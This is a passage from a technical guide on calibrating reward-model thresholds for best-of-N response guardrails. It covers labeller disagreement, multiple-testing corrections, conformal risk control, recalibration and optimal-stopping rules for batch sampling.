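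This check can't detect the distortion from near-duplicates. Each of the two near-copies above gets 31 acceptances for every 38 rejections, a rate of 45%. This rate matches the fitted score of −0.2, even though 62% of labellers would accept the response. To find such errors, labellers have to judge a sample of held-out responses one at a time.

The operator can then group these responses by score and compare the predicted acceptance rate with the actual rate. For scores near 1, the predicted rate is about 73%. If labellers accept only 60%, those scores are about 0.6 too high. The operator should compare the rates separately for each type of prompt, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall average.

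If the error is similar across all types of prompt, a small correction may be enough. The operator fits two numbers, a and b, so that σ(aR + b) matches the new labels. Marín corrected the routing model in a similar way, by refitting two parameters on 982 held-out lists. On another set of lists, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy fell from 3.7% to 1.7%. Neither correction can fix errors that differ between types of prompt.

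### When labellers disagree

Even a perfectly calibrated score can only reflect the labellers' standards, which vary. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators compared most pairs of responses, and their agreement was only 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped the pairs where even those differed widely, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping pairs without a clear overall preference raised it to 0.878. These figures measure agreement on which response is better, and agreement on whether a response is acceptable could be higher or lower.

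Filtering out disputed labels suits a ranking model but is risky for a threshold. Suppose 70% of labellers would accept a type of response, three labellers judge each one, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. Acceptances then make up 93% of the remaining labels, because three acceptances are far more likely than three rejections. The log-odds of acceptance triple, from 0.85 to 2.54. A threshold of 2.2, meant to require acceptance by 90% of labellers, would let through responses that only 68% accept. Keeping every vote and letting the scores of disputed responses settle near zero is safer.

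A score near zero can still mean either that all the labellers are unsure or that half firmly accept the response and half firmly reject it. Rho and Lee treat the sign of the score as the average preference of the labeller population, which hides the difference. More labels from the same people won't settle a firm split. The operator has to decide whose standard applies, for example by letting a safety reviewer's rejection override the other votes.

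Labeller assignment can also create false differences between prompts. If strict labellers handle all the medical questions and lenient ones handle all the billing questions, the reward model will learn to treat medical responses as less acceptable than equally good billing responses. Assigning prompts to labellers at random prevents this. Having every labeller also judge the same small set of responses makes it possible to compare how often each one chooses "none".

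How much judges disagree also depends on the question. The legal study had four language models label the same 2,400 responses. Their agreement, on the same kind of scale, was 0.998 on whether a response had attempted an answer, 0.771 on whether an attempted answer was correct, and 0.379 on whether the supplied documents supported it. The last figure is low partly because the judges found most answers fully supported, which makes agreement by chance more likely. In raw terms, two judges still gave different verdicts on support in about 16% of comparisons.

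## Set the threshold for the number of candidates

If a reward model is well calibrated, half of labellers would accept a response that scores zero. Zero is a reasonable threshold for a single response, but it is too low for the best of 32, because the model is more likely to overrate at least one response when it scores more of them. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as N increases. They aim to make a hard prompt no more likely to produce a passing response in N draws than in one.

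### From hard prompts to a threshold

The operator starts with a large set of candidate prompts, draws B responses to each, and counts the responses that score above zero. A binomial test then gives the probability of a count that low or lower if the true pass rate were p_min, the lowest rate that the operator would expect of any reasonable model:

p-value = P(Bin(B, p_min) ≤ count)

A prompt counts as hard if this probability is below a chosen significance level. The operator then pools the scores of all the responses to the hard prompts. Let F(r) be the share of pooled scores at or below r, so that F(0) is the chance that a single response fails to score above zero. If N responses are independent draws from the pool, the chance that all of them score at or below r is F(r)^N. Rho and Lee choose the threshold τ_N so that

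F(τ_N)^N = F(0)

which gives

τ_N = max{F⁻¹(F(0)^(1/N)), 0}

Here F⁻¹(q) is the score at quantile q of the pool. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the threshold from falling below the border of acceptability.

Suppose 95% of the pooled scores are at or below zero. A single response then has a 5% chance of passing a threshold of zero, but the chance that at least one of 32 responses passes is 81%. To bring that chance back down to 5%, each response can have only a 0.16% chance of passing, so τ_32 is the 99.84th percentile of the pool.

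In their own test, Rho and Lee used 500 candidate prompts, a minimum pass rate of 5% and a significance level of 1%. With 150 responses per prompt, these settings give the earlier rule that a prompt is hard if at most one response scores above zero. A prompt with two passes doesn't qualify, because a model with a true pass rate of 5% has a 1.8% chance of at most two passes, which is above the 1% significance level. For a hard prompt, F(0) is therefore at least 149/150, or 0.993. The table shows the resulting thresholds. The third column applies σ to each threshold, and the fourth follows from the bound on F(0).

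| N | τ_N | Labellers who would accept a response at the threshold | Pooled scores above the threshold, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.260 | 56% | 1 in 600 |
| 8 | 0.380 | 59% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 12 | 0.517 | 63% | 1 in 1,800 |
| 16 | 0.599 | 65% | 1 in 2,400 |
| 20 | 0.659 | 66% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 24 | 0.698 | 67% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 28 | 0.727 | 67% | 1 in 4,200 |
| 32 | 0.748 | 68% | 1 in 4,800 |

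These numbers can't be reused in other systems because they depend on the scale of the scores. The true scores in this test run from −1 to 1, so τ_32, at 0.748, is about three quarters of the way from zero to the maximum. In a system where good responses score 4 or 5, the same threshold might stop very few responses.

### The same correction as for multiple tests

The formula is the Šidák correction, which statisticians use when they run several tests at once. If one test has a probability α of a false alarm, m independent tests have a probability 1 − (1 − α)^m of at least one false alarm. To keep that overall probability at α, each test must have a false-alarm probability of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). With α = 1 − F(0) and m = N, this is the share of pooled scores above τ_N. The better-known Bonferroni correction, α/m, is slightly stricter. In the example with 32 responses, each response would have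 a 0.156% chance of passing under Bonferroni instead of 0.160%.

The correction is exact for independent tests and too strict for positively dependent ones. Separate calls to the same model with the same prompt are usually independent. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) lists some ways they can become correlated, such as a change of model version during data collection or the batching of requests on a server. Passes then tend to cluster in the same draws, so fewer draws contain a pass than the formula predicts.

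Pooling also hides differences between prompts. F is an average over all hard prompts, but the N responses all answer the same prompt. Suppose one hard prompt in ten produces all of the scores above τ_32 in the 5% example. With 32 responses, each of these risky prompts has a 40% chance that at least one response passes, and the other prompts have no chance. The average is 4%, within the intended 5%, but users who send the risky prompts get much less protection than that.

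### How little data the threshold rests on

At most one pooled score in about 4,800 lies above τ_32. Rho and Lee do not report how many of their 500 candidates were hard. If 100 were, the pool has 15,000 scores, and at most about three lie above τ_32. If all 500 were hard, at most about 16 do.

Three passing scores are too few to estimate reliably how often future responses will pass. With 15,000 independent scores and an intended 0.7% chance of at least one pass in 32 draws, the true chance could plausibly be between 0.2% and 1.9%. The real uncertainty is larger because scores for the same prompt tend to be similar.

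Using the same responses to select the hard prompts and to build the pool causes another error. Suppose 1% of all responses to each candidate prompt would score above zero. A prompt counts as hard if at most one of its 150 sampled responses scores above zero, which happens 56% of the time. Among the sampled responses to the selected prompts, only 0.4% score above zero. The threshold stays about right, because the selection removes scores above zero and scores above τ_N in roughly the same proportion. But an operator who reads the error level from the pool will get 0.4% instead of the true 1%. Drawing fresh responses to the hard prompts before building F avoids this error.

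### Repeated checks raise the pass rate

Rho and Lee's sampling loop checks the best score so far after every batch and stops as soon as that score passes the threshold. With batches of 16 and a budget of 32, it compares the best of 16 with 0.599 and then, if necessary, the best of 32 with 0.748. Each threshold is correct for a single check at that sample size, but the loop can make two checks and returns a response if either one passes. The figures below are calculated from Rho and Lee's published formulas, not taken from their experiment.

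Suppose there are L batches of n responses each. Because the thresholds rise, a response that fails the check after its own batch can't pass a later one. The guardrail therefore withholds everything only if all n responses in each batch j score at or below τ_nj, the threshold for n × j responses. For batch j, this has probability

F(τ_nj)^n = (F(0)^(1/nj))^n = F(0)^(1/j)

Multiplying over the batches and subtracting from 1 gives the chance of a pass at any check:

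P(any pass) = 1 − F(0)^(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L)

The batch size cancels out, so only the number of checks matters.

| Checks (L) | Exponent | Chance of a pass if F(0) = 0.95 | Chance of a pass if F(0) = 0.993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.08 | 10% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 2.72 | 13% | 1.8% |

The chance of a pass on these prompts is about 1.5 times the intended level with two checks and more than 2.5 times that level with eight.

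Using the final threshold, τ_N, at every check solves the problem. The guardrail then withholds everything only if all N responses score at or below τ_N, and the probability of that is F(0) however often it checks. But the loop stops early less often and delivers fewer answers. Suppose that on an easier prompt 10% of responses score above 0.599 and 4% score above 0.748. With the rising thresholds, the loop stops after the first 16 responses 81% of the time and delivers an answer 90% of the time overall. With 0.748 at both checks, these figures fall to 48% and 73%.

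As a compromise, the operator can keep the thresholds rising but make each one stricter by multiplying the sample size by the exponent in the table before looking up the threshold. With two checks, the operator uses τ_24, or 0.698, after 16 responses and τ_48 after 32. The chance of passing at least one check is then exactly 1 − F(0) again.

The same gap can arise in any system that calibrates each check separately and stops at the first success. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had several language models debate a question over four rounds and calibrated a threshold for each round. They state that their guarantee holds at any round chosen in advance but does not automatically extend to stopping at the first round that gives a single clear answer.

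### A pass is not the same as an error

Rho and Lee's formula limits how often a response to a hard prompt passes, acceptable or not. If half of the passing responses are rare good ones, false acceptances occur at half the rate the formula maintains. The higher threshold then withholds good responses as well as bad ones.

A more serious problem is that the test for hard prompts uses the reward model's own scores, so the pool excludes the prompts on which the reward model is most wrong. Suppose the support chatbot answers every late-delivery complaint by promising a $50 credit that the company does not offer, and the reward model scores each promise 0.8. All 150 responses pass, so the prompt counts as easy and its scores are left out of F. Because 0.8 is above the τ_32 threshold of 0.748, the guardrail delivers the false promise every time.

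The operator also doesn't choose the error level, which is 1 − F(0) and depends on the settings of the binomial test. Rho and Lee's settings limit it to 0.7%. Raising the minimum pass rate from 5% to 10% would let prompts with up to six passes count as hard, and the error level could then reach 4%.

The number of responses per prompt can matter even more. Suppose an operator keeps the 5% minimum and the 1% significance level but draws 100 responses per prompt instead of 150. Only prompts with no passes then count as hard, so F(0) is 1 and F⁻¹(1), the highest score in the pool, is at most zero. The formula gives a threshold of zero for every N, which removes the correction. The correction disappears in this way for any number of responses from 90 to 129. With fewer than 90, no prompt can count as hard.

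An operator can avoid these problems by choosing a level α directly and pooling only responses that people have labelled unacceptable. If G is the distribution of their scores, the threshold τ_N satisfies G(τ_N)^N = 1 − α. But for α = 5% and N = 32, only one unacceptable response in 624 can score above the threshold, so getting even ten scores above it would take more than 6,000 labelled unacceptable responses.

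### Choose the error rate with labelled winners

Conformal risk control needs far fewer labels, because people only have to judge the winner of each draw. The operator runs best-of-N on n random prompts, has people label the n winners, and chooses α, the acceptable rate of false acceptances. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general rule for setting the threshold. Applied to a guardrail, it selects the lowest threshold at which

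(b + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where b is the number of unacceptable winners that score above the threshold. With 500 labelled winners and a target of 2%, b can be at most 9. The rule can't be satisfied unless n is at least 1/α − 1, so a 1% target needs at least 99 labelled prompts and a 0.1% target needs 999.

This approach needs no separate correction for N, because each labelled response is already the best of N. It also covers the false promises of a credit, since a random sample of prompts will include some late-delivery complaints if they are common. *CORA (2026)* applies the same rule to agents that operate mobile phone apps, where a failure is an unsafe action that the agent executes.

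The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and future prompts, so a particular threshold can miss the target. With 500 labels and nine allowed failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.4%. Allowing only four failures would give about 97% confidence that the true rate is at most 2%.

The guarantee is also an average over prompts. If a tenth of prompts are hard and all the failures occur on them, a 2% overall failure rate means a 20% failure rate on hard prompts. An operator who wants to focus on the worst cases, as Rho and Lee do, can have people identify hard prompts, then calibrate the threshold on a random sample of those prompts and use it for all traffic.

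**Errors among delivered responses.** The rule controls the share of all prompts that lead to a false acceptance, not the share of delivered responses that are unacceptable. If the guardrail delivers responses to only 20% of prompts, a 1% false-acceptance rate over all prompts can mean that 5% of delivered responses are unacceptable. The description of *CORA* does not clearly separate these two rates. It states that at most 1% of autonomous actions will be harmful, but the average in its formula includes the actions that the system blocks.

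Controlling the share of delivered responses that are unacceptable is harder because raising the threshold can increase it. If 3 of the 100 responses delivered at a threshold of 0.5 are unacceptable, and 2 of the 40 delivered at 0.7 are, the share rises from 3% to 5%. The standard rule requires a loss that never rises with the threshold, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the rule can fail by almost any amount.

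Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a guarantee for this case that depends on how stable the threshold is. The error rate among delivered responses is at most

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where K measures how many places the threshold can move in the ranking of scores when one calibration example is removed. The operator can estimate E[K] by resampling the calibration data. With α = 5%, 1,000 labels and an average K of 3, the bound is about 5.6%. K should be small if the reward model ranks responses reasonably well.

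**Early exits.** Stopping at the first batch with a passing response can also break the standard rule, because the threshold then affects which response the guardrail delivers. Suppose the best response in the first batch is acceptable and scores 0.65, while the best in the second is unacceptable and scores 0.9. A threshold of 0.6 at both checks delivers the acceptable response, but a threshold of 0.7 rejects it and delivers the unacceptable one. To restore the guarantee, the operator can count a prompt as a failure at a given threshold if that threshold or any higher one would deliver an unacceptable response. This requires labels for the best response so far after each batch, not just the final one.

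Counting failures this way makes the threshold stricter, but the drawback may be small. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) made a similar adjustment in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* when they calibrated a system for writing biographies and solving mathematics problems, and found that it had a negligible effect. The adjustment doesn't work for the error rate among delivered responses, because it counts every acceptable response as if the guardrail had withheld it. The rule can then never reach its target, so it withholds everything. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a milder adjustment to the average loss instead of to each prompt's loss, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set.

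Sometimes an operator knows how many prompts the system can leave unanswered, for example because only a few human agents are available. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate budget for each action that a filter can trigger, such as withholding a response or drawing a new one, and makes each filter as strict as its budget allows. If every withheld response counts equally against the budget, the method needs scores but no acceptability labels.

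*SAFER (2025)* uses one risk level to set the number of samples and another to set a filtering threshold. It calibrates the threshold only on prompts where at least one sampled answer is acceptable. That suits a system designed to keep good answers, but a guardrail matters most when none of the sampled answers is acceptable.

All these guarantees depend on the accuracy of the labels. Mouzouni found that a language-model judge, called once per answer, approved between 38% and 94% of incorrect answers. If such a judge labels the winners and never rejects a good one, a certified rate of 2% would correspond to a true rate of 3.2% at the low end of that range and 33% at the high end.

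A method with a formal guarantee doesn't necessarily catch more errors than a simple threshold. In *From Debate to Decision*, conformal calibration at a 5% level flagged 82% of the 586 cases where the models all agreed on a wrong answer. Simple thresholds on probability or entropy caught a similar share, though without a guarantee.

### Certify a threshold while the system runs

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration prompts and future prompts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds for a random split of last month's traffic, but not for a system that changes every week. Anytime-valid tests avoid the assumption by updating the evidence after every output, and their error guarantee holds however often the operator checks the results.

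Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use the example of a hospital that retrains its own question-answering model weekly. An automatic verifier checks each answer for problems such as a wrong dosage, and the hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail. The method keeps a kind of betting account for each candidate threshold, starting with a capital of 1. Whenever a threshold would release an answer, its capital changes by the factor

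1 − λ × (failure − α)

where failure is 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 if it passes, and λ is the size of the bet, which the method sets before seeing the result. Passing answers increase the capital and failing ones reduce it.

If a threshold's true failure rate is α or higher, its capital does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The method certifies a threshold when its capital reaches 1/δ, and uses the most permissive certified threshold. It withholds every response until it has certified a threshold.

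Certification can be slow. With 15 candidate thresholds, a 5% failure budget and a 5% overall chance of wrongly certifying a threshold, the capital must reach about 490. Each passing answer multiplies the capital by at most 1.026, so certification takes at least 239 answers that the threshold would release, even if none fails. At the bet size that gives this maximum, one failure would halve the capital.

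Unlike standard conformal risk control, this method bounds the failure rate among released answers, and it allows model updates between answers. The bound is α plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. It holds if failure rates rise as the threshold becomes more permissive and changes over time stay within set limits. In Khosravi and Huo's experiments, this was the only one of ten methods that both met its guarantee and kept releasing answers in every setting. A best-of-N guardrail could use it by treating each winner as the answer, but it would need a verdict on every winner, including those it withholds. That is practical with an automatic check for arithmetic or citations, but expensive if people have to judge each response.

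Another anytime-valid method needs no labels, but it instead certifies that the language model gives one answer more than half the time. In *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, Singh and Chowdhury (2026) group responses by final answer and keep a betting account for each answer. An account grows when a new response gives its answer and shrinks otherwise. Sampling stops when one account is large enough to certify its answer. At their usual settings, seven identical answers in a row are enough. The chance of ever certifying an answer without a majority is at most α, however many distinct answers appear. The reward model affects only how fast the accounts grow, so its errors can't invalidate the certificate.

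The certificate does not show that the answer is correct. If 90% of the support chatbot's responses say that the company never refunds payments, the method will quickly certify that false claim. Singh and Chowdhury acknowledge this and rely on the majority answer usually being right. With a small model on math problems and a limit of 512 samples, the method stopped early on 65.2% of prompts, and 94.5% of the answers it certified were correct. The other 5.5% were wrong, even though at most 0.4% of the certificates were invalid at any error level tested. The method also needs independent samples and final answers that a program can extract and compare, which rules out most open-ended chat.

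### When to recalibrate

A threshold depends on both the language model and the reward model, so changing either one requires new calibration data. A new system prompt or sampling temperature also requires it, because either can change the scores as much as a new model version. Retraining the reward model can change the scale of all its scores, and stricter instructions for labellers change what counts as a failure.

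When N changes, the threshold is easier to update with Rho and Lee's formula, because the operator can compute the new τ_N from the stored pool. A conformal threshold requires new winners, which the operator can select from stored responses if there are enough for each prompt.

The calibration also stops being valid when users start sending different prompts. If only the mix of topics changes, the operator can reweight the old data. For example, if billing questions made up 20% of the calibration set but are now 40% of traffic, each billing example gets a weight of 2 and every other example a weight of 0.75. Reweighting doesn't help if people design prompts to get past the guardrail, which Mouzouni says the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. It also can't correct for a hand-picked calibration set unless the operator knows how the selection differed from real traffic.

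Between recalibrations, an operator can rerun a fixed set of hard prompts to look for changes without collecting labels. With 100 such prompts, 32 responses each, and a single check at an intended level of 0.7%, fewer than one prompt should produce a pass on average. Four or more would do so by chance about once in 200 runs. More passes could mean that the language model has improved or that the reward model now overrates its responses, so people should read the passing responses before anyone changes the threshold.

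## Choose batch sizes and decide when to stop sampling

After setting a threshold, the operator still has to decide how many responses to draw, how many to draw at once, and when to stop.

### How the loop works

For each prompt, the sampling loop of Rho and Lee runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of responses and score each one.
2. Find the highest-scoring response in all the batches so far.
3. If its score is above the threshold, return it and stop.
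4. If not, draw another batch, unless the budget has run out.
5. If the budget has run out, use the fallback.

Rho and Lee describe two settings. The guardrail setting uses the rising thresholds from the previous section and returns nothing if no response passes. The accelerator setting keeps the threshold at zero and stops at the first batch with an acceptable response, which cut the average time by 22% in their test. They recommend the accelerator setting for tasks such as summarising non-critical documents, where a slightly worse answer does little harm. Stopping early in either setting may return a lower-scoring response than full best-of-32.

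Smaller batches waste fewer draws but can keep the user waiting longer. Suppose 10% of the responses to a prompt would pass a fixed threshold, and the budget is 32 draws. The loop finds a passing response 97% of the time whatever the batch size, but the number of draws and rounds of waiting varies widely with batch size.

| Batch size | Average rounds | Average draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
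| 4 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 1 | 32 |

Increasing the batch size from one response to four removes most of the waiting and adds only 1.6 draws, while increasing it from 16 to 32 adds 13 draws and removes very little waiting.

### When another draw is worth its cost

Neither setting accounts for whether the possible improvement from another draw justifies the extra computation. The accelerator stops at a score of 0.1 even if the next response would probably score 2. The economist Martin Weitzman's 1970s solution to the Pandora's box problem gives a rule for weighing the two. In that problem, a searcher pays a fee to open each box, finds a random prize inside, and keeps the best prize found. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each response as a box. The prize is the response's score,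 and the fee c is the computation needed to generate it.

If the searcher knows the distribution of prizes and all the boxes are alike, the best policy is to stop at the first score that reaches a threshold τ, defined by

E[max(r − τ, 0)] = c

The left side is the average amount by which a new score r exceeds τ, counting it as zero when r falls short. On average, another draw gains more than it costs until the best score so far reaches τ. The cost of earlier draws is already spent, so the threshold stays the same however long the search has lasted.

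The calculation is simplest for percentiles, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the best response so far is at percentile u. A new response beats it with probability 1 − u, and by (1 − u)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain is therefore (1 − u)²/2, and setting this equal to c gives

τ = 1 − √(2c)

If percentiles run from 0 to 1 and each draw carries a penalty of 0.005, the stopping threshold is 0.9. One response in ten exceeds it, so the search takes 10 draws on average. The returned response's percentile is uniformly distributed between 0.9 and 1, so it averages 0.95. Fixed best-of-N averages N/(N + 1), so it needs 19 draws to match that. The threshold search therefore uses 47% fewer draws on average, and Jacobson and colleagues show that this saving approaches one half as N grows.

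After deducting for the draws, the stopping rule is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, compared with 0.864 for the best fixed choice, N = 13. The rule does better because it stops early when it draws a good response and keeps sampling on prompts where the first draws are poor. The number of draws is also less predictable, since 12% of searches take more than 20 and 3% take more than 32.

The value of c has to account for scoring each response as well as generating it. If scoring takes as much compute as generation, c doubles to 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.86, and the average search takes 7 draws. An operator who left out scoring would make 10 draws on average. Scoring can also take more compute than generation. One experiment described below used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. Compute per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size,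 so scoring took over 20 times as much compute as generation, although a reward model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once.

### Learn the stopping score while sampling

The operator doesn't know the distribution of scores for a new prompt, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate it during the search. After a minimum number of draws, their algorithm fits a curve to the scores above the median and calculates an optimistic estimate of the threshold, near the top of the range that the data allow. It stops only when the best score reaches this estimate. A less optimistic estimate could otherwise lead it to stop too soon after a few mediocre early draws.

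Reward scales also differ between prompts, so a fixed price per draw would mean something different for each one. Kalayci and colleagues deal with this by comparing each response with a benchmark κ, the estimated 99th percentile of the model's scores on that prompt. A response with score v gets an "acceptance rate" of

min{2e^v / (e^v + e^κ), 1}

A response that scores at or above the benchmark gets a rate of 100%, one that scores 0.2 below it gets 90%, and one that scores 1 below it gets 54%. Adding a constant to every score leaves these rates unchanged, so the arbitrary offset in Bradley-Terry scores doesn't affect them.

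Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the acceptance rates. Jacobson and colleagues found that scores from one public reward model, ArmoRM, typically had a spread of only 0.005 to 0.01 within a prompt. On that scale, a response three spreads below the benchmark gets an acceptance rate of about 99%, so the search would stop almost at once. To avoid this, they first divide all scores by the typical spread within a prompt. An operator can estimate that spread well enough from 50 prompts with 20 responses each.

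Like a percentile, the acceptance rate only compares a response with others from the same model, so despite its name, it doesn't measure whether the response is acceptable.

Kalayci and colleagues tested their adaptive algorithm on 200 prompts from two public datasets, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. For each of the 1,600 combinations, they generated 960 responses and replayed them in 100 random orders. They then found the fixed N that matched the algorithm's average acceptance rate. For target rates of 75% or more, the algorithm needed 15% to 35% fewer draws than fixed N. The reduction was around 20% at a target of 80% and around 30% at 90%, then shrank as the target approached 100%, because the search kept reaching the limit on draws. When both methods used the same average number of draws, the algorithm found the higher-scoring response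 about 54% of the time, counting ties as half.

These savings are smaller than the 47% in the uniform example, partly because the algorithm must use some draws to learn the distribution. The results are also based entirely on the reward models' scores, so they don't show whether users would find the chosen responses equally good.

### Why one at a time is slow

The responses to a prompt are independent, so a server with spare capacity can generate them all at once. If each response takes five seconds, drawing them one at a time in the uniform example takes 50 seconds on average, and 12% of users wait more than 100 seconds. A single batch of 19 might take little more than five seconds. Jacobson and colleagues argue that even doubling the wait to halve the computation is rarely worthwhile.

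Large batches can be slow too. If the server is full, some responses have to wait to start. Even if they all start together, the batch finishes only when its longest response does, and each additional response can slow the others slightly. The system must also score the batch before it can decide whether to continue.

Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Pandora's Box*, extend the stopping rule by adding a fixed cost for every batch. They prove that, with a known distribution and no limit on batches, the best policy is to keep drawing the same type of batch until a score exceeds a fixed threshold. That threshold is the score at which the expected gain from another batch equals its whole cost. For percentiles, the expected gain from n new responses is

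n/(n + 1) − u + uⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)

With one language model, the operator can calculate the threshold for each batch size and choose the size that gives the highest threshold. This works because the threshold equals the average value of the search after costs. Suppose each response still costs 0.005 and the wait for each batch costs 0.02. The best batch size is then eight, with a threshold of 0.856, and the search takes 1.4 batches on average, or about 11 responses. Sampling one response at a time is now worth 0.776, less than the 0.844 from a single batch of 13. The adaptive search in batches of eight still beats that single batch, but its advantage has fallen from 0.036 to 0.013.

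In this example, any batch of 6 to 10 responses comes within 0.002 of the best value, so an operator can choose whichever of these sizes suits the server.

Combining different language models in a batch is harder. In an example from Dughmi and colleagues, each batch costs 10 plus 1 per box. A box that pays 100 a tenth of the time loses 1 on average if opened alone, and a box that always pays 9 loses 2. Opening both together gains 6.1 on average, because the safe box still pays 9 when the risky one pays nothing. A batch could similarly include one reliable model and one that occasionally gives an excellent response. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly, and they prove that even deciding whether any combination is worth its cost is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

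### Use at most two batches

Jacobson and colleagues limit the search to at most two batches. The system draws the first batch, scores it, and records how long that took. It then estimates the percentile of the best response and, for each allowed size of a second batch, calculates the expected gain minus a penalty for the predicted computation and waiting time. It draws a second batch of the size with the highest net gain, or stops if no size has a positive one.

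With the prices above, suppose the best of the first eight responses is at the 85th percentile. Eight more would raise the best percentile by 0.065 on average and cost 0.06, so a second batch is barely worthwhile. If the first batch took twice as long as usual, the second probably will too, which raises its cost to 0.08, so the system stops. If the best response is already at the 95th percentile, eight more would add only 0.009 on average, so the system stops even on a fast server.

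Jacobson and colleagues evaluated the method in a simulation that reused the stored responses of Kalayci and colleagues and added a third reward model, for 24 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset. The simulation drew waiting times at random, with a mean of five seconds for a batch of 80 and large variation between requests, and used the same server speed for both batches of a request. They converted waiting time into an equivalent number of draws, added it to the actual draws, and measured how much the method reduced this total compared with best-of-40 at the same average percentile.

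| Effect of batch size on waiting time | Price of one second | Saved | Saved with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Nothing | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| None (fully parallel) | 10 draws | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| None (fully parallel) | 100 draws | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Half the time grows with size | 10 draws | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| Half the time grows with size | 100 draws | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| All the time grows with size | 10 draws | 14.0% | 28.2% |
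| All the time grows with size | 100 draws | 28.2% | 39.6% |

The last column is for a system that knows the true percentile of its best response. The real method has to estimate that percentile from the first batch, so it saves 10.1% instead of 25.0% when waiting is free. An unlimited one-at-a-time search with perfect knowledge would save 48.75%. With a first batch of 40, a simple version of the estimate understated the expected gain from 40 more responses by 49%. Training a correction on other prompts removed nearly all of this bias, but individual estimates were still noisy.

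The savings disappear when waiting is weighted heavily and batches run in parallel. If each second of waiting counts as 100 draws, a five-second wait counts as 500, so best-of-40 totals 540. A second batch would add another 500, so drawing one large batch and stopping gives a lower total. When waiting time is proportional to batch size, a smaller first batch also saves time. Measuring the server's speed helps most in this case. With the heavier weight on waiting, the method saved 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored how long the first batch took.

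These figures assume that the system predicts waiting times as well as the simulated server allows. When the two batches' waiting times were only weakly related, a version that assumed they were equal did worse than one that ignored the first batch's time. Jacobson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a live server. To choose the two penalties, they recommend replaying held-out traffic at many settings, plotting average reward, waiting time and number of draws, and picking a combination that meets the operator's targets.

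### Other ways to save draws

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a prompt's scores follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. After three initial draws, the method updates its estimates of both with each new score and stops when the expected gain from continuing falls below the penalty for each draw. With a limit of 32, it averaged 5 to 16 draws on mathematics problems, depending on the language model. For a small Llama model, it averaged 15.8 draws and 32.8% accuracy, compared with 33.4% using all 32 draws. For Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 6.5 draws and 54.0% accuracy, compared with 55.2% using all 32.

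These savings of 50% to 84% are not directly comparable with the much smaller savings of Kalayci and colleagues, because BEACON's baseline always drew 32 responses and was slightly more accurate than BEACON. A smaller fixed N might have matched BEACON's accuracy, and the saving compared with that N would be lower.

Wan and colleagues also tested BEACON in batches. Batches of four were 2.31 times as fast as sampling one response at a time, but raised the average number of draws from 15.8 to 17.2. Batches of eight were 2.85 times as fast, but averaged 19.4 draws and used 65% more memory. Drawing eight at a time cuts the number of rounds by a factor of about 6.5, so each batch must have taken more than twice as long as a single response. Even small batches can therefore fall well short of running fully in parallel on a real server.

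AdaBoN, a method from Raman and colleagues, saves computation when an operator has many prompts to process together, as in an overnight job. It draws a first batch of responses for every prompt, then gives more of a shared budget to the prompts where more sampling looks most useful. A single live request has no other prompts to share the budget with, so, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, AdaBoN uses as many draws as best-of-N and takes twice as long.

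Speculative rejection saves tokens by scoring unfinished responses, estimating how they will turn out, and abandoning the weak ones. The extra scoring could cancel the savings if the reward model is large. An operator could combine speculative rejection with a stopping rule, which determines how many responses to start. But a guardrail should apply its threshold only to finished responses, since a support reply that begins well can still end by promising a credit that doesn't exist.

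### Combine the risk threshold with the cost threshold

All these cost rules can stop at a bad response, since even a response at the 90th percentile can be unacceptable on a hard prompt. A guardrail therefore needs two thresholds. The risk threshold from the previous section determines whether it may deliver a response, and the cost threshold determines whether a better one is worth looking for.

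To compare the risk threshold with the cost threshold, the operator has to put them on the same scale, for example by converting the 90th percentile into a score for each prompt. Suppose the risk threshold is 0.75. On an easy question about opening hours, the 90th percentile might be a score of 2.1. A response that scores 1.2 is then acceptable, but another batch is worth sampling. On a difficult refund dispute, the 90th percentile might be −0.6. A response that scores −0.5 passes the cost threshold, but the guardrail must not deliver it because it falls below the risk threshold.

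After each batch, the system can apply these rules:

- **Best score above both thresholds:** deliver the response.
- **Above the risk threshold only:** draw another batch if the budget allows, or else deliver the response.
- **Below the risk threshold:** draw another batch if the chance that it produces a passing response justifies the cost, or else use the fallback.

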